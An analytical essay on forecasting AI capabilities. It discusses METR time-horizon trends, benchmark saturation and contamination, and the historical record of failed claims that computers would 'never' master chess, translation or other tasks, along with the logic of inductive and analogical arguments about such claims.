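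METR's 2025 paper found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. In the new estimates, the doubling time depended heavily on the start date of the data.

The last column below gives the date when each trend would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The extrapolations start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes.

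| Data since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | mid-2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | end of 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | end of 2027 |

METR later corrected an error that had raised some recent values by up to 20 per cent, so these dates are slightly early. The larger problem is that the same measurements support dates two and a half years apart.

There is no purely statistical way to choose between the rows. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast five years ahead has about twice the error variance when it is based on two years of data rather than seven. They also found that forecasts of technology costs improved with more years of data, up to 16, the longest period in their main comparison. This favours the long series unless the rate has changed, in which case the early years mostly describe a process that has ended.

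Epoch AI found signs of such a change in its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From April 2024 the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, the time horizon would have doubled about every four months since April 2024 and every seven or eight months before then. These figures are close to METR's range, but the two measures are not independent because they cover many of the same models.

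These measures also have a ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated". Once models can do almost every task in a set, it can no longer show whether they are improving quickly, slowly or not at all. If the trend line flattened at that point, it would therefore not be evidence for the stall form, and any extension of the line beyond it would be a guess.

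METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

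AI models' low scores on tests of judgement are the best current evidence for arguing from the direction of a trend that AI will never be able to do something, because the scores have a possible cause. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. But a low score at one date doesn't show that the trend is flat. Someone would have to repeat the same tests on later models to find out whether judgement is improving slowly or not at all.

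### Which models belong in the trend

The forecast also depends on which models are included. In a separate study in November, METR examined unreleased models at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

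METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called this figure very uncertain. If it is roughly right, progress in AI now affects the rate of further progress, and a straight line from earlier years will be too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

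Naam doubts that any of these trend lines describes real work. He compared them with two AI companies' internal figures for the length of task that models completed 80 per cent of the time. That length was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The horizons people had extrapolated from the index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The gap may be partly because METR timed generally skilled programmers, who can take up to ten times as long as someone who knows the particular field.

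A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If models improved as fast at real work as they do on the tests, they would close it in 1.2 years at the fastest of METR's three rates and 2.7 years at the slowest. Naam thinks it will take longer, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That is a good reason to push the dates back, but four months is a very short period for estimating a new rate.

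## What became of earlier claims that computers would never do something

Since the 1950s, people have made claims about what computers cannot do, and many are now old enough to check, whereas it will take years to find out whether today's trends hold. The exact wording matters, because someone who said "not soon" was not wrong if a machine succeeded forty years later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people tend to misremember their failed predictions as correct, so only what they wrote at the time should count.

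### Chess

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was mocking Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a program by MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962. Dreyfus's remark may therefore have been false when he wrote it, but he did not specify who counts as an amateur.

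Dreyfus also claimed more broadly that games like chess were open to digital computers "to only a small extent". To choose a move, a player has to judge, for example, whether a piece is in danger, which depends on the whole position. He argued that a program with fixed definitions of these terms would play crudely, while one that followed up every consequence would get stuck in a loop and never move. People avoid the problem by making their definitions only as precise as the situation requires.

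In 1967 Dreyfus played against MacHack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. Papert, who had arranged the game, says that a newsletter reprinted it with Dreyfus's statement that no program can play amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert replied that "no program can" could mean either that no such program exists or that none could exist. In an interview quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*, Greenblatt recalled Dreyfus making stronger statements, to the effect that computers would never be any good at chess.

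*The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, so the game refuted very little. His larger claim was that good chess required a human tolerance of ambiguity. That claim had failed by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer without this tolerance, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a more specific claim in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that no program that did nothing but play chess would be able to beat everyone. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his explanation that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but "They will be programs of general intelligence", and they might get bored and ask to talk about poetry.

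Hofstadter's reason came from psychology. According to his former student Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the online discussion *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he had befriended Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player. Hearst pointed to experiments showing that experts choose moves by recognising patterns on the board. Chess programs instead searched huge numbers of continuations. Hearst concluded that they would never match the best players without a general ability to recognise patterns and abstract concepts.

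Hearst was right about how people play chess, but wrong that a machine had to play the same way. Deep Blue played extraordinarily good moves even though it could not answer the question "What is checkmate?", as Davis remarked after Kasparov beat an earlier version of the program in 1996.

Hofstadter openly gave up his claim about chess. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the New York Times in 1996, in a report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. In 2014 he told a group of Google researchers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a later podcast interview, he said he had to start assigning meaning to what chatbots produce, and therefore some degree of thinking.

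A much weaker claim about chess failed more quickly. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) recalls telling his AI students after the 1996 match that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. Deep Blue won the rematch the following year.

### Translation, objects and pictures

In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, used a short story to show its limits. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English speaker knows at once that this pen is an enclosure for a small child, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing instrument. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

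Bar-Hillel thought the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he dismissed the idea of giving it one as a fantasy. He was right about the research of his time. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that early workers had solved many problems, "but just the simplest ones", and adds that five US government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on translation research in ten years. Today's language models choose the right meaning of "pen" because they have picked up a great deal of general knowledge from their training text. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs such knowledge, but he did not foresee that a machine might acquire it without anyone writing the encyclopedia.

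In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, adding that even an imaginary "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By 2023, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. This doesn't refute LeCun's broader view that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence.

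In June 2022, the writer Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor bet on whether image generators, which often muddled the parts of a scene, would improve. Asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, they might put the key in the wrong place. Alexander expected larger models to fix this, and Vitor doubted it. They agreed on five descriptions, with ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model produced at least one correct picture for at least three of the five.

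Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, using Google's Imagen model. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. Many readers disagreed with his scoring, and he withdrew the announcement. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms. The bet was easier to settle than the other claims because it had a date and a pass mark, but Alexander still misjudged the result the first time.

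| Claim | Ground | Strength | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: "no existing or imaginable program" can tell which "pen" is meant | Translation needs general knowledge | Never | Language models do it in the 2020s |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can master chess "to only a small extent" | Good play needs tolerance of ambiguity | Not by this method | Deep Blue beats the world champion in 1997 |
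| Hofstadter, 1979: programs that can beat anyone "will be programs of general intelligence" | Experts recognise patterns | Not by this method | Deep Blue, 1997 |
| McDermott, 1996: "many years" before computers challenge the best players | Kasparov had just won | Not soon | Deep Blue, a year later |
| LeCun, 2022: "no text in the world" explains why the object moves with the table | The information is not in text | Not by this method | Correct answers by 2023 |
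| Vitor, 2022: bet against correct pictures from larger models by June 2025 | Size will not cure the fault | Not by this method, not soon | GPT-4o meets the terms in 2025 |

### Two tests that began near zero

Some recent tests show that a record of failure can quickly go out of date. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

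The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected set after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the 2025 models had in fact solved all of them, their score would have been only about 47 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's published results, the best score among models available at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. All three scores used the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same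 day with other software that used features designed by OpenAI, but only its 62.7 per cent score is comparable with the earlier ones.

Both organisations built their tests to measure progress, and neither had claimed that computers would never do these tasks, so a high score does not prove them wrong. It does count against anyone who treated the early scores as a sign of a permanent limit. In July 2025 the best AI failed at about 95 per cent of Tier 4 problems, but that failure rate was a very poor guide to the next fourteen months.

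### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who claim that human-level general intelligence is mathematically impossible for machines, object that the test scores are inflated. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that test questions and answers leak into the text used to train models (contamination), that many tests are badly made, and that companies tune their models to do well on the tests. They appeal to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

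Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of its problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When a newer test with private code came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while similar models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test is also harder, so the presence of test problems in training data explains only part of the gap.

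Contamination makes a model's score too high because the model has seen the answers, but many of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. The flaws OpenAI found affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent, and a perfect programmer might have lost marks on many of those.

The objection is also strong against multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Researchers hid one of the wrong options in some questions, and some commercial models could still guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the question before. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no method of detecting contamination reliably in all cases. They also criticise Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, because some companies privately tried out many versions of a model and published only the best result.

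They do not discuss FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3. FrontierMath is partly open to the objection that a model may already have seen the answers. OpenAI paid for much of it and has had access to many of the problems, so leaks are harder to rule out for an OpenAI model. The environments behind the ARC-AGI-3 scores are not public. Companies could still train models on similar games without knowing the answers, and the score would then be a better measure of skill at such games than of general intelligence.

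Contamination may also have affected two of the claims in the table. Bar-Hillel's sentence has appeared in textbooks for decades, so a model could have memorised the answer. LeCun's example has been available as text since people wrote down what he said. A fair test of these claims needs new sentences and new objects. This doubt doesn't apply to Deep Blue's win, because nobody could have known Kasparov's moves in advance.

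Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that faulty tests do not prove their own claim, because a test that overstates models' abilities does not show that models lack them. They also accept that models have made more modest gains on tests that resist contamination. But they predict that tests with unseen, constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with anything missing from their training data. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is evidence against that prediction, but it is not decisive, because games with fixed rules are much tidier than the changing environments Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

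### Forecasts that were too hopeful

The optimists' record is no better. In 1957, Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A year later, he and his colleagues said that the theorem and the music needed only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In October 1960, their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

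Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late. In 1996 he told the New York Times he had not understood that computers would catch up with people more through brute calculation than through skill at choosing which moves to examine. He and Hofstadter had therefore made a similar mistake about how a machine would play, although Simon had said "within ten years" and Hofstadter had said "no".

In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, said that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus noted in 1965 that this had not happened. That same year, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Machines still cannot do all such work, more than forty years after the 1985 deadline.

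The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop stated that ten selected scientists, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on one or more problems such as using language, forming concepts and self-improvement. Armstrong and colleagues call this estimate wildly inaccurate, but think it would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time. The workshop's organisers had designed computers and programming languages, had broken the problem into parts, and had a good record of solving hard problems with simple models. Their mistake was to assume that if they could capture part of a concept like language in a formal model, they could capture the rest. Their computers also had very little memory. The IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had 73,728 bits, or about 9 kilobytes.

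Armstrong and colleagues also analysed 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They found the dates "little better than random guesses". Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still to come.

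Many of the 95 predictions give dates that are still in the future, and even a random guess may turn out right. But the collection shows that expertise gave little help. Armstrong and colleagues think the main reason is that forecasters in this field rarely find out quickly whether they were right, so they cannot learn from their mistakes. People who say computers will "never" do something also lack this quick feedback.

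### What computers still cannot do well

Some earlier claims still hold. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, whereas people solve every environment, so the best models of late 2026 still do not learn unfamiliar games as reliably as people do. They are also still weak at the tasks in METR's November study that need judgement. Landgrebe and Smith add that models writing software often ignore how the rest of a system is built, and that people need to review the results carefully. Their main evidence is one set of outages at Amazon in March 2026, which is too little to show how common the problem is.

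These are all failures to do something well or reliably enough. Other claims remain open because there is no agreed test for them. Computers now produce sonnets in seconds, but that does not show whether they meet Jefferson's requirement that a sonnet come from felt emotion.

### Have sceptics always been wrong?

The failed claims in the table suggest that the next claim that computers will never do something will probably fail as well. This is a meta-induction, an inference from how past predictions of some kind turned out to how the next one will. Under Laplace's rule, six failed claims out of six give a 7 in 8 chance that the next will fail. This record doesn't show that computers will eventually do everything, because Turing proved that every digital computer will fail on certain questions.

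That calculation would need the six claims to be a fair sample, but they are famous because machines refuted them. As the first section explained, one success can refute a "never" claim, but no amount of waiting can prove one. A list of "never" claims settled by experience will therefore contain only false ones, however good the sceptics' judgement was.

Suppose people have made 100 such claims, 60 of them true, and machines have so far disproved half of the 40 false ones. The list of settled claims then has 20 failures and no successes, yet three-quarters of the 80 open claims are true. If instead all 100 were false and machines had so far disproved a fifth of them, the list would look the same. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many claims people have made, which nobody has counted, and how quickly machines disprove the false ones.

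Claims with deadlines are a better sample, because they can turn out either way. Sceptics have been right about many of them. Simon predicted that computers would succeed at chess within ten years and at all human work within twenty, and Gelernter predicted success in number theory within three. All three predictions failed. People rarely remember that the sceptics were right, because "not within twenty years" is a dull prediction.

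The six failures are also not independent. Deep Blue alone refuted all three chess claims, and large neural networks trained on vast amounts of data refuted the other three. Counting two failures would be closer to the truth than counting six. Laplace's rule would then give a 3 in 4 chance that the next claim fails, and the selection problem would remain.

Vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether some predictions were right. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with correctly predicting that decent chess computers were a long way off, while Papert treats his loss to MacHack VI two years later as an embarrassment. Both views are defensible, because nobody had said how well a program must play to be decent. Papert saw that Dreyfus had a problem whether or not MacHack VI was a "significant" development. If it was not, then Dreyfus's position allowed for computers that played creditable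 tournament chess, and his criticism of the optimists lost its force. If it was, he had been wrong about chess, and others had less reason to trust the method he used to find the limits of computers. The Dartmouth proposal is similarly vague, since almost any result might count as "a significant advance".

People may also change the standard after a computer meets it. In 1996 the philosopher John Searle called chess "a trivial game" from a mathematical point of view, and said that a machine that plays it better than people is no more important than a pocket calculator. The forecaster Paul Saffo asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested the board game go, at which a computer beat a top player in 2016. McDermott complained in 1997 that many people were rushing to deny that Deep Blue was intelligent. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* says that either machines could think as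 well as the smartest people or chess was "not such a deep game after all".

Changing one's mind about chess is reasonable, since Deep Blue's success was good evidence that the game needs less general intelligence than people had thought. Hofstadter did this fairly, because he admitted his prediction had failed. It is unfair to treat machines' losses at chess as proof that they lack intelligence and then call the game trivial once they win.

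Optimists have moved their standards too. Dreyfus quotes the philosopher Michael Scriven, who said in 1959 that machines were "already capable of a good game" of chess, when the programs of the time played badly. Papert traces another exaggeration to 1956, when Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, worked through some rules by hand and found an elegant proof of a simple theorem about triangles. As people repeated the story, they said that a program had generated a new proof, and later that a computer had invented it. The mathematician Pappus had already given the proof in about AD 300. More recently, Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's predictions. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

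### What to ask of the next "never"

The reasons behind the old claims are more useful than the number of claims. Most of the sceptics in the table argued that a task needs some ability or knowledge that computers lack. This argument can fail because the task does not need it, as when Deep Blue won at chess without human pattern recognition. It can also fail because a machine acquires it in a way the sceptic did not foresee, as when language models picked up general knowledge from text. In both cases the sceptic may have been right about how people do the task and about the machines of the day.

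A claim that computers will never do X because X needs Y requires separate evidence that no machine could do X without Y and that no machine could acquire Y. If the only evidence is that people use Y and current computers lack it, the record is a good reason to distrust the word "never", but a much weaker reason to expect success soon. Bar-Hillel's claim held for about sixty years and Dreyfus's view of chess for about thirty, so a sceptic who is wrong about "never" can still be right for decades.

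In a current example, Landgrebe and Smith say that much of what people do depends on practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness, and that machines cannot acquire it because nobody could ever supply the relevant training data. This resembles LeCun's claim that no text contained the facts about the table. Practical skill may well be harder to record than facts about tables, and the failure of LeCun's example does not show that theirs will fail. But people can be filmed at work, and sensors can measure their movements and the forces they apply. To support "never", Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no such recording could be enough, and name a task at which every machine will fail without the missing data.

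## Whether an argument that fails in one domain fails in all

A common reply to the argument from the record is to apply it to something else. If the same reasoning would have told people in 1900 that aeroplanes were impossible, why trust it about computers? This reply is the symmetry objection. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The argument about computers has the form "No A has done X in all this time, so no A ever will."
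2. Applied to another subject, this form leads from true premises to a false conclusion.
3. A form of argument that does this even once is no good anywhere.
4. So the argument about computers is no good.

Even if the objection succeeds, computers may still never do X, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### Minsky's visitor from Mars

Marvin Minsky gave the best-known version in *Are People Machines?*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He was answering people who say machines can behave only in lifeless, mechanical ways. He imagined a visitor from Mars who came a billion years ago and judged the future of life on Earth "from watching clumps of cells that hadn't even learned to crawl". Minsky thought people who judge future machines by present ones are in the same position.

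He concluded only that we cannot tell from today's machines how much later ones may do, and did not claim that they would do everything people do. He expected change, noting that our first intuitions about computers came from the machines of the 1940s, which had only thousands of parts. By the time he wrote, computers had millions, and people were building machines with billions for AI research. He then said that "rhetoric won't settle anything" and went back to explaining how minds might work.

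The record was reasonable evidence that crawling would take a long time to appear, and the visitor's only mistake was to conclude that it never would. Life had existed for at least 2.5 billion years without crawling, and the oldest known trails of crawling animals date from about 450 million years after the visit. Laplace's rule would have given a 15 per cent chance of crawling within that time and a 29 per cent chance within a billion years. The visitor could have said with more than 99.9 per cent confidence that nothing on Earth would crawl in the next million years, and would have been right.

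Minsky's example also suffers from selection bias, because anyone who tells the story lives on a planet where life did evolve to crawl. Nobody knows on how many planets it never does. Even on Earth, most of the lineages alive a billion years ago have died out or remain microbes. If a visitor had picked one clump of cells at random and predicted that its descendants would never crawl, the prediction would almost certainly have been right. The story therefore shows that the argument can fail, but not how often it does.

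### Refuting one argument with another

Logicians call it refutation by logical analogy when a critic keeps the core of an argument, changes the inessential parts, and produces a parallel argument that nobody would accept (Govier, 1985, *Logical Analogies*). One of Govier's examples comes from the British doctor Penelope Leach. Some people defended group care for very young children by arguing that toddlers adapt to it. Leach replied that a thirteen-year-old girl who has to run the household after her mother's death will also adapt, but nobody thinks this makes the arrangement good for her.

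One parallel argument is enough to show that a deductive argument's form is invalid. Suppose someone argues that all thinking things are physical and all computers are physical, so all computers think. By the same reasoning, all cats are animals and all dogs are animals, so all dogs are cats. The second argument has true premises and a false conclusion, so the form it shares with the first is invalid.

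The symmetry objection works the same way against anyone who says the record *proves* computers will never do X. They need a premise such as "If a kind of thing has failed to do something for a very long time, it will never do it." The history of life is a counterexample to this premise.

When pressed, most people who argue from the record would say only that it makes "never" probable. A counterexample weakens this claim much less. A forecaster whose predictions of rain are right 95 per cent of the time will be wrong about 50 times in 1,000, but none of those errors is a good reason to ignore tomorrow's forecast. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (Juthe, 2008) gives the example of a girl who has red spots and a fever, and therefore presumably has measles. Finding another child with spots and a fever but no measles does not refute this reasoning, because nobody claimed that it always works.

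The third premise of the symmetry objection is therefore false for inductive arguments. These should be judged by how often they fail, which a critic cannot learn by looking only for failures. The list of refuted "never" claims likewise includes only failures, so it cannot show how often such claims fail.

A parallel argument can still defeat an inductive one if it exposes something the inductive argument lacks. In a dispute Govier discusses, the writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because nearly all heroin addicts had begun by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts had also begun by drinking water.

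The reply works because Podhoretz did not say how many people smoke marijuana and never take heroin. Nearly everybody drinks water, so drinking it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is no evidence of a link to heroin. But if 90 per cent of addicts had smoked marijuana and only 30 per cent of other people had, the ratio would be 3, and the comparison with water would no longer be fair. Podhoretz would then have some evidence of a link, though not proof that marijuana causes people to take heroin.

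Minsky's visitor did not ask how long crawling animals should take to evolve if they can evolve at all, so 2.5 billion years without them seemed like stronger evidence than it was. People who cite fifty years of computing as evidence that AI will never do X likewise often don't ask how likely X was to appear in that time if it is possible.

A defender may deny that the two arguments are parallel, and logic alone cannot settle whether they are. Govier compares "Joe is famous, and anyone famous is rich, so Joe is rich" with "Sherlock Holmes is fictional, and anyone fictional is real, so Sherlock Holmes is real". The wording follows the same pattern, but most philosophers would hesitate to say that the arguments share a form, because being real is not an ordinary property like being rich. People have to judge which features of an argument matter before they can say what its form is.

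Juthe goes further and holds that two arguments can be parallel without having the same logical form, provided that the parts that matter correspond one to one. On either view, the critic must argue that the histories of life and computers are alike in whatever made the visitor's prediction wrong, not just that both include long records of failure.

### Bismuth and wax

According to *Analogical Reasoning*, a chapter of an open logic textbook, judgements about inductive arguments have less to do with form than with content. John Norton has turned this observation into a theory. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

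- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do.

Inferring the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples has the same form as making that inference about wax. Chemists are so confident in the inference about bismuth that textbooks give the melting points of elements after measurements on only a few samples, but the inference about wax is unreliable. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

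Norton explains the difference by a fact about the two materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons, so one sample is a poor guide to another. Norton's slogan, "All induction is local," expresses his view that every good induction depends on some fact of this kind, and that such facts hold only within particular subjects.

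Norton argues that a general rule can't be saved by adding a condition, such as that the things in question must form a uniform class. He says nobody can explain what "uniform" means here without mentioning particular facts about things like bismuth and wax. Otherwise it means only "the kind of class for which this inference works", which is circular. Even the rule about elements has exceptions, since sulphur has several forms with different melting points.

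If Norton is right, an argument that fails for life may still hold for computers, just as one that fails for wax may still hold for bismuth. But the argument's form does not support it, so a defender has to provide a fact about computers that does.

Whether a finding about some computers generalizes to all of them depends on the property. Every digital computer has the limits that Turing proved, but skill at a task varies from one computer to another.

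A letter in The New York Review of Books made a similar complaint about a sceptic, the mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed AI research for the British government's science funders in 1973. According to the letter, his case for ending British funding for AI was mostly that optimistic predictions had always disappointed, so further optimism was unjustified. He offered one cause for the failures, the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must examine grows out of control as a problem gets larger. The letter objected that programs might soon learn to ignore most of those possibilities, which Lighthill could not rule out without a better account of why the attempts had failed.

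An obvious difficulty for Norton's theory is that the facts that support an induction are themselves known from experience, so each seems to need a further fact to support it. Norton argues that this does not bring back Hume's problem. Whether or not he is right, his practical advice to make an induction safer by learning more about its subject is sound. His theory still allows likelihood ratios, because he accepts the standard methods wherever local facts justify them. But a critic who assigns a probability to fifty years of failure needs facts about computing to choose the number.

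### Four long records of failure

Four old ambitions give a rough test of what we can infer from the length of a record of failure. The starting dates are approximate, and each record ends when somebody succeeded or scientists had good grounds for calling the goal impossible.

| Goal | Record of failure | Length | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powered flight | 1480s, when Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines, to 1903 | 420 years | Achieved |
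| Perpetual motion | 1150, when the Indian mathematician Bhaskara described a self-turning wheel, to the 1840s | 700 years | Impossible |
| Gold from other metals | AD 300, the time of the earliest alchemist whose works survive, to 1941 | 1,600 years | Achieved |
| Squaring the circle | 450 BC to 1882 | 2,300 years | Impossible |

When the four famous cases are sorted by how long people had failed at them, the achieved goals alternate with the impossible ones, so no number of years separates the two groups. Four cases are too few to show that the length of failure never matters, and anyone who chooses them already knows how they turned out. But they do show that even a thousand years of failure can mislead in either direction.

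Theory distinguishes the cases much better. A perpetual motion machine would put out more energy than it takes in, or run forever against friction with no energy supply. In the 1840s, physicists established that energy is neither created nor destroyed, which rules out such machines whatever their design.

Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass and a finite number of steps. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square needs a side of √π. Starting from a length of 1, these tools can produce only lengths that come from adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation, so √π does not either, and nobody can construct the square.

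Even the proof that the circle cannot be squared with a straightedge and compass rules out only that method. Greek geometers could already square the circle using the quadratrix, a curve that a straightedge and compass cannot draw.

The alchemists could never have made gold with their method, however long they tried. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is, with 82 for lead and 79 for gold. Chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons outside the nucleus and involve roughly a million times too little energy to remove a proton. In 1941, physicists at Harvard made gold from mercury by bombarding it with neutrons. Dreyfus made the same point about lead, writing that people succeeded only after they abandoned the alchemists' approach and worked on the nucleus.

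The alchemists also wanted to get rich, and they would still fail at that today. Between 2015 and 2018, collisions at the CERN laboratory near Geneva turned lead into about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold. So lead can be turned into gold, but never by chemistry, and so far no one has done it at a profit.

People always had evidence that the record on flight was misleading, because birds are heavier than air and fly. Birds did not prove that a machine with an engine could fly, and some people thought they had a theory showing it couldn't. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that doubling a flying machine's dimensions makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. His geometry was right, but a larger machine can also fly faster, and lift grows with the square of speed.

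Newcomb's mistake is a warning against treating any theoretical argument as decisive. A theory can be used to tell whether a goal is possible only if the theory is true and covers every way of reaching that goal. Before such a theory existed, people could not have reliably told which of the four goals were possible, and they should have been unsure about all of them.

### What could make computers different

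Part of the symmetry objection holds. Anyone who accepts the argument about computers but rejects it about life, flight and gold must identify a relevant difference, meaning a fact that makes the inference better in one case than in the others. Juthe derives such requirements from the principle of relevant similarity, by which the same judgement applies to two things that are alike with no relevant difference. He thinks rational discussion would be impossible without this principle.

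Life and computers differ in many ways, so we need a way to tell which differences are relevant. We can ask whether the prediction would change if the difference disappeared. Turing used the same kind of test on a supposed similarity. People thought it important that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, but Babbage's mechanical Analytical Engine could in principle have done the same computations as an electrical machine. Turing called the similarity superficial because using electricity changes a machine's speed but not what it can compute.

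One possible difference is that evolution had billions of years, whereas computers have had only decades. This is relevant, but it doesn't support the claim that computers will "never" do something. The visitor could cite 2.5 billion years of failure and was still wrong, and a critic of computers can cite far less. The difference might support the claim that computers will also need a very long time, but only if they improve about as slowly as living things evolve, and they plainly improve faster, at least in memory and speed.

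Another difference is that people design computers, whereas evolution had no designer. A sceptic can use this to argue that engineers must understand an ability before they can build it, and that nobody understands the ability in question. Evolution required no such understanding, because it could keep whatever happened to work.

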